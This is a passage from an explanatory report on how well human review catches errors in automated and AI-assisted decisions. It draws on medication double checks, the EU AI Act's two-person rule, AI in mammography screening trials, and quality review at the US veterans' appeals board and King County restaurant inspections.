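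The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and looked at about as much of each one. The article suggests that people who checked boards after the robot looked without taking in what they saw. The sample was small, the result rests on five defects, and an earlier experiment with robot partners found no drop in measured performance. But if the explanation is right, a record of how long a caseworker kept a file open is poor evidence that he paid attention to it.

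In a blind check, the second checker does not see the first checker's verdict. This removes one reason to relax, because the second checker cannot tell whether the first has already found the problem. With an AI system, the system's recommendation has to be hidden too. A supervisor who does not know what the caseworker decided, but sees the same recommendation to refuse and the same income figure, can still make the same mistake.

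Ghanem therefore recommends that reviewers make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's, as in the experiments Green discusses. He predicts that reviewers who see the machine's decision first will miss more of its errors, though existing studies support this only indirectly. Blind checking takes longer, because the second person has to work through the whole file and someone then has to settle the disagreements. It also helps little with errors that are hard for everyone to catch, such as a misclassified payment that only a document on page nine explains.

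### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for decades. In many, two nurses must verify the drug, dose and patient before giving certain medicines. Most of the research below comes from real wards, where staff are busy and a missed error can harm a patient, but none of it concerns AI.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. According to NursingCenter (2019), only seven of the 13 tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors. NursingCenter counts two of the three good studies as favourable to double-checking, while the US government's patient safety agency counts one. Double checks detected the wrong vial more often than single checks. They also caught more errors in complicated dose calculations, but that difference was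 not statistically significant.

A review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Most of the comparative studies had not established whether the second check was independent. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the American non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices, argues that hospitals should not abandon independent double checks because of the review, but should use them judiciously. This is reasonable because weak studies cannot show that a check is useless, though they also give a hospital little reason to require one for every medicine.

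One older study suggests that double-checking can have little benefit where errors are already rare. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that nurses in that study made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The error rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but preventing one error meant double-checking about 1,160 medicines. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

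In the most informative study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 patients in children's wards. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds five milligrams. Primed checks were very common, but they did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check.

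*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog post from the consultancy Human Reliability, gives further details. Its author used an AI model to help summarise the research. Nurses complied with the double-checking policy more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of administrations received a truly independent check. Errors fell slightly when nurses chose to do a double check that the policy did not require. Nurses may have picked the cases that worried them, or taken a check more seriously when it was their own idea. The optional checks were not assigned at random, so the study's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

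Hospitals did carry out their rule, then, but without making the second check independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on how nurses follow these policies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also warns that a signature does not show that the second nurse checked independently. An agency that requires a second signature on every AI-assisted refusal should expect similar problems.

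The same blog post summarises a 2023 review of two-person checking outside healthcare. The review found nine studies, most with small samples of students, and no evidence that two people detect more errors than one. The nine appear to include some of the flight and chemical-plant experiments described above, so the review adds less new evidence than nine separate studies would.

### The EU's two-person rule

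The European Union nevertheless requires a second reviewer for one kind of AI. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera with a watch list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

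An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The recital allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, so an organisation may need to add only one person.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. Police are not exempt without such a law. But a country that uses the exception widely would remove the second check from decisions where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or trouble at a border. The rule would still cover, for example, a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out banned fans.

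The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, as White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

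Some features of the rule fit the evidence. Because both people must confirm a match, either can stop a wrong one. This makes sense where a false match does more harm than a missed one. The word "separately" presumably rules out two colleagues looking at one screen and agreeing. And if the organisation records each person's answer under their own name, it can give them the individual feedback that restored the advantage of pairs in Cymek's experiments.

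But the article does not require a blind check. The second person may know that the first confirmed the match, and both may start from the system's suggestion that the two faces belong to the same man. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 200 are false, and the first checker confirms half of the false ones. If the second checker confirms half of the remaining 100, 50 false matches get through. If the same resemblances tend to fool her and she confirms 90, she removes only 10.

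Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 5% of the 800 correct matches, 40 are lost with one checker and 78 with two. A stadium could easily accept that, but the police might not, which may help explain why the Act lets legislators decide whether the rule is proportionate for police use.

The London police officers in Green's survey often accepted wrong face matches. If officers generally trust the software too much, a second officer with the same training is likely to trust it too. A stricter procedure could show each checker the camera image with several similar faces, without revealing which one the system had chosen. The organisation would then learn whether both checkers picked the same face.

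Skitka's results are also mildly encouraging for Article 14's duty to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, since training about specific errors helped people somewhat in resisting wrong directives. But that training was much more concrete than the bare notice that Laux and Ruschemeier fear providers will issue.

All of this evidence is indirect, because the simulator participants monitored machines under time pressure, the nurses checked one another, and neither group compared faces. Experiments in which two people review the same AI advice seem scarce outside radiology, where having two doctors read the same scan is established practice. An organisation would have to test its own staff before relying on the rule.

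### Planting errors to test reviewers

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, which is straightforward but may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk, or researchers can run experiments on the oversight. For the two-person rule, an auditor might check that two names appear beside every match, while researchers would measure how many false matches the two people stopped.

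In one such experiment, the agency plants wrong recommendations in past files, as in the test of forty caseworkers imagined for Green's plan, but mixes the files into the ordinary queue. It counts how many of the errors reviewers catch and withdraws the planted cases before they affect anyone.

*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, shows how much detail a test of this kind can provide. Participants dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight items, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and only 55% noticed a drug of the wrong strength or form. They carried out a median of just one of the seven steps in the double check. An average catch rate would have hidden the allergy result, and a signed form would not have shown that steps were missed.

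Planted errors can also show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem proposes a ratio for pairs of software tools. An agency could adapt it to people by dividing the second reviewer's miss rate on planted errors that the first reviewer missed by the second reviewer's miss rate on all planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the two reviewers' misses are independent. In the example at the start of this section, the second reviewer would catch 40% of errors when working alone but catches only 10% of those the first reviewer missed, so the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

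An agency would need several hundred planted errors to decide with confidence whether the second reading was worth the time. If the first reviewer catches 40 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 50%. Only the 60 misses help to measure c₂. If the second reviewer catches six of them, the true c₂ could be between roughly 5% and 20%, and each extra error caught in the 10,000 cases could take anywhere from 14 to 56 hours.

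The test may improve reviewing as well as measure it. Managers often cannot see real errors, so they cannot tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Planted errors let them give each reviewer feedback. Ghanem also expects occasional planted errors to keep reviewers alert when a system is nearly always right. The organisation has to keep the planted cases secret and change them regularly, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. It also has to think of the right errors to plant. An agency that had never noticed its software miscounting maintenance arrears would probably not include that mistake in the test.

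## Double reading of mammograms with AI

Many cancers missed in breast screening are found within a few years, so programmes can learn what their reviewers missed without planting errors. Most European programmes already have a second reviewer, and researchers have tested several ways of giving part of that reviewer's work to AI. Most of these studies followed real decisions about patients, unlike the simulator experiments with pairs.

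### How double reading works

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Under double reading, two radiologists each look at a woman's images and decide whether anything is suspicious enough to call her back for further tests. In Germany they read independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall her (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some British centres hold this last stage, called arbitration or a consensus meeting, only when the two readers disagree, while others also hold it when both want a recall.

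A second reader finds cancers that the first misses. In the screening programme described in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, one of the two radiologists had judged the mammogram normal in 23% of the cancers that screening found. A single reader picked at random would have missed about half of those, or roughly one in nine of all the cancers found.

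Arbitration mostly removes false alarms. One UK unit held consensus meetings on 815 disagreements over two years and recalled 312 of the women, 40 of whom had cancer (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*). The other 503 avoided further tests. But panels make mistakes too. In the programme with the 23% figure, women whose cases a panel had dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared.

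### Why detection is not enough

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The recall rate is the share of women called back for further tests. A programme could raise its detection rate just by recalling more women, but most of them would turn out to be healthy after an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy.

Even if recalls stay the same, finding more cancers may not help anyone. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Doctors call detecting these cancers overdiagnosis, and it may lead to unnecessary surgery.

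Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. If a new process finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. But not all of them are reviewers' errors. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, radiologists could see no sign of cancer on the mammograms even in hindsight.

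### The MASAI trial

AI can replace one of the two readers, raise an alert after a radiologist has passed a case as normal, or sort cases so that only the riskier ones get two readers. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the last of these. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the early results.

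The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For the riskier cases, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image but hid the marks until the radiologist had read the image without them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

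| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Detection rate per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (plausible range 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, which raise the most concern about overdiagnosis, did not increase.

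*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval-cancer results a year later. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it did, but it did not show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

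Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity with AI: screening found 80.5% of all known cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This gain is less impressive than it looks. The interval rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had a cancer developing, so most of the extra cancers probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the other group. Some of those will appear at a later screening, which would mean that the AI group's cancers were found early. Others may never cause harm, yet finding such cancers still raises sensitivity.

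The trial also took the second reader away from most cases and, at the same time, gave the remaining reader the AI's scores and marks, so it cannot show how many cancers the missing second readers would have caught with the same help. It does show that, at these four sites, mostly single reading with AI found more cancers than double reading without it, with far less work. All four sites used the same AI product and the same make of X-ray machine.

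### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger and more varied, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every case. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal". It also had a feature the researchers call a safety net. If a radiologist passed a case that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

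After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI software. Some used it to work quickly through the cases tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the easy cases tended to end up in the AI group. The researchers discovered this while collecting data and had to change their analysis plan. Their new method gave most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the case as normal.

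The AI group's recall rate was 16% higher than the comparison group's before adjustment and 2.5% lower after it. The researchers ran several further checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, and found no sign of remaining bias. Still, the result depends on their having identified every important reason a radiologist might choose the AI for a particular case. MASAI did not need that assumption because women were randomly assigned to groups. Some members of the PRAIM team also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

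More than half of PRAIM's increase in cancer detection came from in situ cancers, and the 2025 paper has no interval-cancer results. The study is useful support for MASAI's finding on detection because it covered many more sites and five makes of X-ray machine, but it would be weak evidence alone.

Radiologists saw the safety net alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

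### Removing readers from low-risk cases

PRAIM also estimates how many cancers human readers find when the software tags an examination as normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal and the other 1,659 among the remaining 105,848.

Readings in the AI viewer took an average of 39 seconds for cases tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others. If both readers always took that long, they spent roughly 170 hours on normal-tagged cases for each cancer they found among them, and about two and a half hours per cancer on the rest. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not time readings in the ordinary software and consensus meetings are not included.

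Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the cases the software tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation counts the 20 cancers as lost but leaves out any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

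For a programme short of radiologists, this is a strong argument for spending less time on low-risk cases, but it doesn't show how much less. MASAI kept at least one reader for every woman, and no trial described here tested having none. If low-risk cases in PRAIM had gone unread, twenty women would have been diagnosed later, though the time saved might have gone into finding other cancers.

### Cancers that only the AI flagged

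An AI reader may detect cancers that both radiologists would miss, but a panel of radiologists usually decides what to do about them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's images, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that the panel recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer (19 of 86), compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a single radiologist's flag (9 of 263).

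The panels seem to have trusted a colleague too much and the software too little. But the 86 women may have been the clearest cases, in which the panel could see the cancer once the AI had pointed to it. Their results reveal little about the 1,800 AI-flagged women whom the panel did not recall. The researchers suggest that the signs may have been less obvious to human eyes, according to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Later interval cancers could show which explanation is right.

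In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from two British National Health Service centres and replaced the second reader's verdict with that of Google's software. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. They used follow-up records covering more than three years to identify which of the 45,602 women had later developed cancer. Google researchers took part in the study.

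| Share of later cancers flagged at the original screening | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Cancers found at the next round, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the AI seemed likely to make many diagnoses earlier. After arbitration, most of that advantage was gone, and Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

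The arbitrating pairs overruled 93 correct AI recalls, and they had some good reasons. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, the software had marked the wrong place, so the pair was looking at healthy tissue. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Many of the women also had older mammograms, which the software did not use, and an area that had not changed for three years may have looked harmless.

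The pairs also correctly overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. Accepting every AI recall would have sent those 2,307 women for tests. The pairs were looking for a few hundred cancers among 8,732 cases, so a panel that trusted the software more would have caught more cancers only by also sending more healthy women for tests.

Arbitration also used up some of the time saved. The number of first and second readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the centres would have saved 36% and 44% of reading time respectively.

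Radiologists can miss the same cancers, which helps to explain these results. Dembrower told her hospital, Capio St Göran, in *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things. If a panel of radiologists makes the final decision, it can dismiss a cancer for the same reason that two radiologists missed it.

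Panels do sometimes recall women whom only the AI has flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added AI to the ordinary double reading of mammograms from 15,356 German women. The AI alone flagged ten of the 115 cancers, and the panel recalled all ten women. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The ten extra diagnoses required 861 more panel discussions and 149 more recalls. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, but all nine were of a type with a relatively good prognosis, so it is unclear how much those women gained.

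### Whether seeing the AI's verdict changes the reading

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median reader caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This is automation bias by omission, in which people miss problems that the system fails to flag.

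Double reading with a consensus discussion may not fix the problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations with and without AI support. After discussion, they caught 81% of cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. However, they correctly cleared 86% of healthy women when using AI, up from 67% without it.

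Half of the women in that experiment had cancer, whereas screening in MASAI found cancer in about one in 200. The radiologists also recalled women much more readily than the original readers of the same images. The AI's restraining effect may therefore have led them to miss more cancers than it would in an ordinary clinic. MASAI is better evidence of the overall effect in practice, and its screening found more cancers in the AI group.

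MASAI's researchers deliberately used the AI's risk scores to create a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would look harder at high-risk cases and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. This helps only if the scores are mostly right. The radiologists didn't simply follow the scores. Even in the highest-risk group, where their instructions favoured recall, they recalled only 38.9% of the women. Hiding the AI's marks until the end of the reading also kept some of the benefit of a blind check.

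### Using the same approach outside medicine

The screening studies measured missed cancers, false alarms and human workload. Few oversight schemes measure all three, and fewer test the effect of removing a reviewer. A benefits agency could try something like MASAI by randomly assigning cases to two groups. Two people would review every case in one group, while in the other only the riskier half would go to a second reviewer.

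The agency would first need a way to tell which cases are risky. In MASAI, the software looked for cancer in an image and a radiologist made the decision. The system in the invented housing case makes a recommendation itself, and it would be just as confident when it miscounted maintenance arrears as when it counted an ordinary salary. If the agency let the system rate its own reliability, the woman's wrongful refusal could be classed as low-risk. It would be safer to flag cases by features that have led to mistakes before, such as a single large payment.

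The agency would also have trouble finding out what its reviewers had missed. A cancer that screening misses often causes symptoms, and a biopsy and a cancer registry then provide evidence that does not depend on the original reader. A woman wrongly refused housing support may never appeal, and her file will still look correct. To measure an equivalent of the interval-cancer rate, the agency would have to investigate some closed cases itself, including ones nobody had complained about.

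The results may not carry over even from one clinic to another. In the British study, the arrangement with AI caught fewer cancers than two human readers on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the software's training images. The comparison included just 35 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. But Warren and colleagues also cite an AI system whose performance changed after an upgrade to an X-ray machine's software. An organisation that removes a human reader because of good test results would need to test again when its equipment, software or the people it serves change.

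## Reviewing a sample of decisions: veterans' appeals and restaurant inspections

Most offices have no equivalent of interval cancers to show what their reviewers missed, so many have a separate team reread a fraction of their decisions. The best evidence on this practice, called sampled quality review, concerns decisions made by people without AI. Years of sampled review of judges' decisions at an American veterans' board had no measurable benefit, but restaurant inspectors in Washington State improved after they began checking one another's work.

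### What a sample can find

Suppose 1% of an agency's decisions contain a certain error, and reviewers always recognise it. The chance that n random cases are all free of the error is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. An agency that rereads 299 random cases therefore has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. At five minutes a case, that takes about 25 hours, compared with 833 hours to reread all 10,000 cases in the earlier example.

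Rarer errors need larger samples. If the error affects one decision in 1,000, the agency has to reread 2,995 cases. The sample must also be larger if reviewers miss errors. If they recognise the 1% error only 40% of the time, they need 748 cases. If they read only the system's summary, and nothing in it looks wrong, they won't find the error in a sample of any size.

Measuring how common an error is takes more cases than noticing it. Three errors in 299 cases could come from a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

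A team that rereads 5% of decisions can fix at most about 5% of the errors, so any larger benefit must come from what the organisation does with the findings.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

American veterans who disagree with a decision about their disability benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Board's roughly 90 judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses can appeal to an independent court, which may reverse the decision or "remand" it, meaning the Board must review the case again.

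In 1998 the Board started a quality review programme. It picked about 5% of draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of its best staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out.

Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) used this random selection as a natural experiment, with data on more than 500,000 cases. If the review worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions and the court should have sent fewer of them back, but neither happened. A companion paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), describes the estimates as precise, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain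 the result.

The comparison cannot rule out that the memos taught judges to write better decisions in general, because the unreviewed cases would then have improved too and the two groups would still have looked the same. But the court kept returning most of the appealed decisions it received, so any general improvement was probably small.

Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), where one of the researchers works, compares this figure with the court's findings. When the quality team had found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time.

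Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, and presumably pick the weaker ones, so the three-quarters figure can't be assumed to hold for all the Board's decisions. Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, make a fairer comparison in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, looking at how the team and the court judged the same decisions. For every six decisions in which the court found the reasoning defective, the quality team had found about one.

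### What the Board counted as an error

The Board's definition of an error became narrower over time, at first for a sensible reason. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out that the Board was counting flaws such as bad formatting, which would never lead the court to return a case. If the Board had not counted them, its accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92%. GAO reported that by 2005 the Board counted only errors that could lead to a reversal or a remand.

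The reviewers were officially looking for the same faults as the court, but they applied a much more lenient standard. Elizabeth Curda, a director at GAO, described a later version of the programme to Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). She reported that Board officials said reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion and so looked only for "undebatable" errors. Most of the team and its chief had to agree before anyone sent a memo.

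That rule excludes much of what the court objects to. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for remanding cases concerned inadequate explanations, and whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable. In the 2022 fiscal year, the team found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts it read under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over the four years to 2022, the court remanded all or part of more than 80% of the cases that reached it.

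In partial defence, Board officials said that the law does not define an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad licence to return cases. They also noted that many remands come out of mediation, without a judge examining the case. But court officials told Curda's team that when the two sides agree to a remand, the VA has generally accepted that it made a mistake or needs more information. A remand does not show that the veteran deserved the benefit, but it lengthens the wait even for veterans who eventually lose.

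Even if judges had fixed every error the team found, the programme would have corrected only a small share of decisions. For example, if the team read 2,500 of the 50,000 drafts in a year and found errors in 8% of them, fixing them all would have corrected 200 decisions, or 0.4% of the total. But judges could ignore the memos. Curda found that the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections, and that it had lost the original error data for two of the four years she examined.

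The incentives help explain why this lasted so long. The accuracy rate appeared in the Board's annual reports and in hearings before Congress, and such performance measures affect an agency's funding. Each error the team recorded lowered the rate, so a stricter team would have made the Board look worse even though it served veterans better. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme's design probably caused its failure, because reporting a high accuracy rate conflicted with correcting errors.

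The accuracy rate also stayed oddly high when the judges were under pressure. Ho and Marcus write that a judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of evidence. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Between 2017 and 2018 the Board raised its output by 62%, to 85,288 decisions, and reported 94% accuracy.

Outside pressure has since changed part of the procedure. By June 2024, judges had to say in writing whether they accepted a memo and would fix the error, according to updates attached to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The Board refused another recommendation, to study how consistently its judges decide similar cases, arguing that judges should be independent and that some variation is proper.

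### Peer review in King County

The health department of King County, which includes Seattle, by contrast saw inconsistency as a problem to fix. Restaurant owners had complained that results depended on which inspector came, and the county was about to make restaurants display a safety rating. In 2014 it asked Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who also worked on the veterans study, to help test a remedy.

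The remedy was peer review, which Ho (2017), in *Does peer review work?*, defines as colleagues in the same job directly evaluating and discussing one another's work. The department randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to take part, while the others worked as before. For 16 weeks, each participant spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared their scores. Scoring separately made it harder for either inspector to leave the work to the other, a problem known as social loafing.

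*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that two inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed in about 60% of inspections. They disagreed even when they saw the same risk to food, because they read the rules differently. This is not surprising, since the model food code is nearly 800 pages long. The inspectors discussed the most confusing rules at weekly meetings, and the department wrote guidance and training on them.

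Ho measured the result on more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone. Two people inspecting a kitchen together might notice more violations than one, even if neither had learned anything from peer review. Peer review raised the number of violations recorded in the solo inspections by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so the differences between inspectors shrank.

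The staff had feared that the visits would cause friction, but many said they learned from them. One experienced inspector routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the programme for the county, write that a year earlier, a slicer that was spotless on the outside but dirty on the inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

The trial could not directly check whether the additional citations were correct, because nobody had a definitive list of the violations in each kitchen. Lenient inspectors might have moved towards stricter colleagues who were citing too much, though the slicer example suggests that at least some of the change was real learning. The trial also tested the visits, meetings and training as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Large differences between inspectors remained afterwards.

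Peer review also took up one working day in five, though the pairs still inspected restaurants on those days. When the county made peer review permanent for all inspectors, it reduced the visits to once every month or two. Ho's trial does not show whether less frequent visits work as well.

A later trial at the US patent office was less encouraging. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, found that peer review led patent examiners to search the scientific literature more and to approve fewer applications at first. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than earlier writing had suggested.

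### Why one worked and the other did not

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that peer review works better than sampled review. The veterans study measured whether checking a decision improved that decision, while the King County trial measured whether checking one another's work improved what inspectors did later, on their own. The Board's reviews might also have improved later work slightly, but nobody tested this.

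Still, the programmes differed in ways that probably affected the results. The Board used its review mainly to produce a number for outsiders, so its reviewers set aside any error that people could argue about. King County made joint visits to find out which rules its staff did not understand, and therefore used disagreements as training material.

Judges and inspectors also received feedback differently. An attorney who did not decide cases sent the judge a memo about one case, and the judge could disregard it. The Board circulated a monthly digest of errors and ran training sessions, but Curda found that it had not systematically checked whether these helped. The inspectors explained their scores to each other on the same day, with the kitchen in front of them, and swapped roles.

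In King County, a disagreement during the trial did not damage the department's reputation or anyone's budget. Those low stakes seem to have mattered, because inspectors behaved differently once a citation could embarrass an owner in public. After the county began displaying ratings in restaurant windows, they cited fewer critical violations, the kind most closely linked to illness. Outside contractors who observed kitchens for Ho and Elias, without reporting to the owners, found no appreciable change in the underlying risks. Publicity therefore seems to have made inspectors more lenient, after peer review had made them stricter.

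The timing of the check does not explain the difference. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviews research on improving officials' decisions and finds that continuous methods, such as peer review and monitoring, tend to do better than later audits and appeals. Ho and Sherman warn that the evidence is limited. The Board's programme failed even though it ran continuously and checked drafts before they went out.

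### Sampling AI-assisted decisions

Sampling could be more valuable for software than it was for the Board. A fault in software tends to recur in every similar case, as the miscounted maintenance arrears would, whereas a mistake in one judge's draft is weak evidence of how the other 89 judges decide. Once reviewers find the fault in a sample, one repair protects every later applicant, and staff can search old files for the same mistake. An "undebatable errors only" rule would be especially harmful for software, because a strange but arguable result may be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of people.

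Peer review applies less directly to AI systems. When two inspectors disagree, the department learns that a rule is unclear, but a program can give the same wrong answer every time. The method suits the people who check the system's output. Two caseworkers could check the same ten files blind, then compare their answers with each other's and the system's.

The VA's benefits staff now use AI-assisted tools on first claims, one level below the Board. According to GAO, the benefits programme paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year. In 2026 a senior official told Congress that the tools had raised accuracy to 93.95%, the highest twelve-month figure in two years (GovCIO Media, *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*).

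That figure counts each medical issue in a claim separately. The War Horse, a news site covering the military, reports a recent accuracy rate of about 94% by issue, below the VA's target of 98%, and 84% for whole claims. The two rates are compatible, because if a claim has three issues and staff have a 94% chance of getting each one right, they will get the whole claim right about 83% of the time. The official chose the rate by issue, though a veteran probably cares more about the rate for whole claims.

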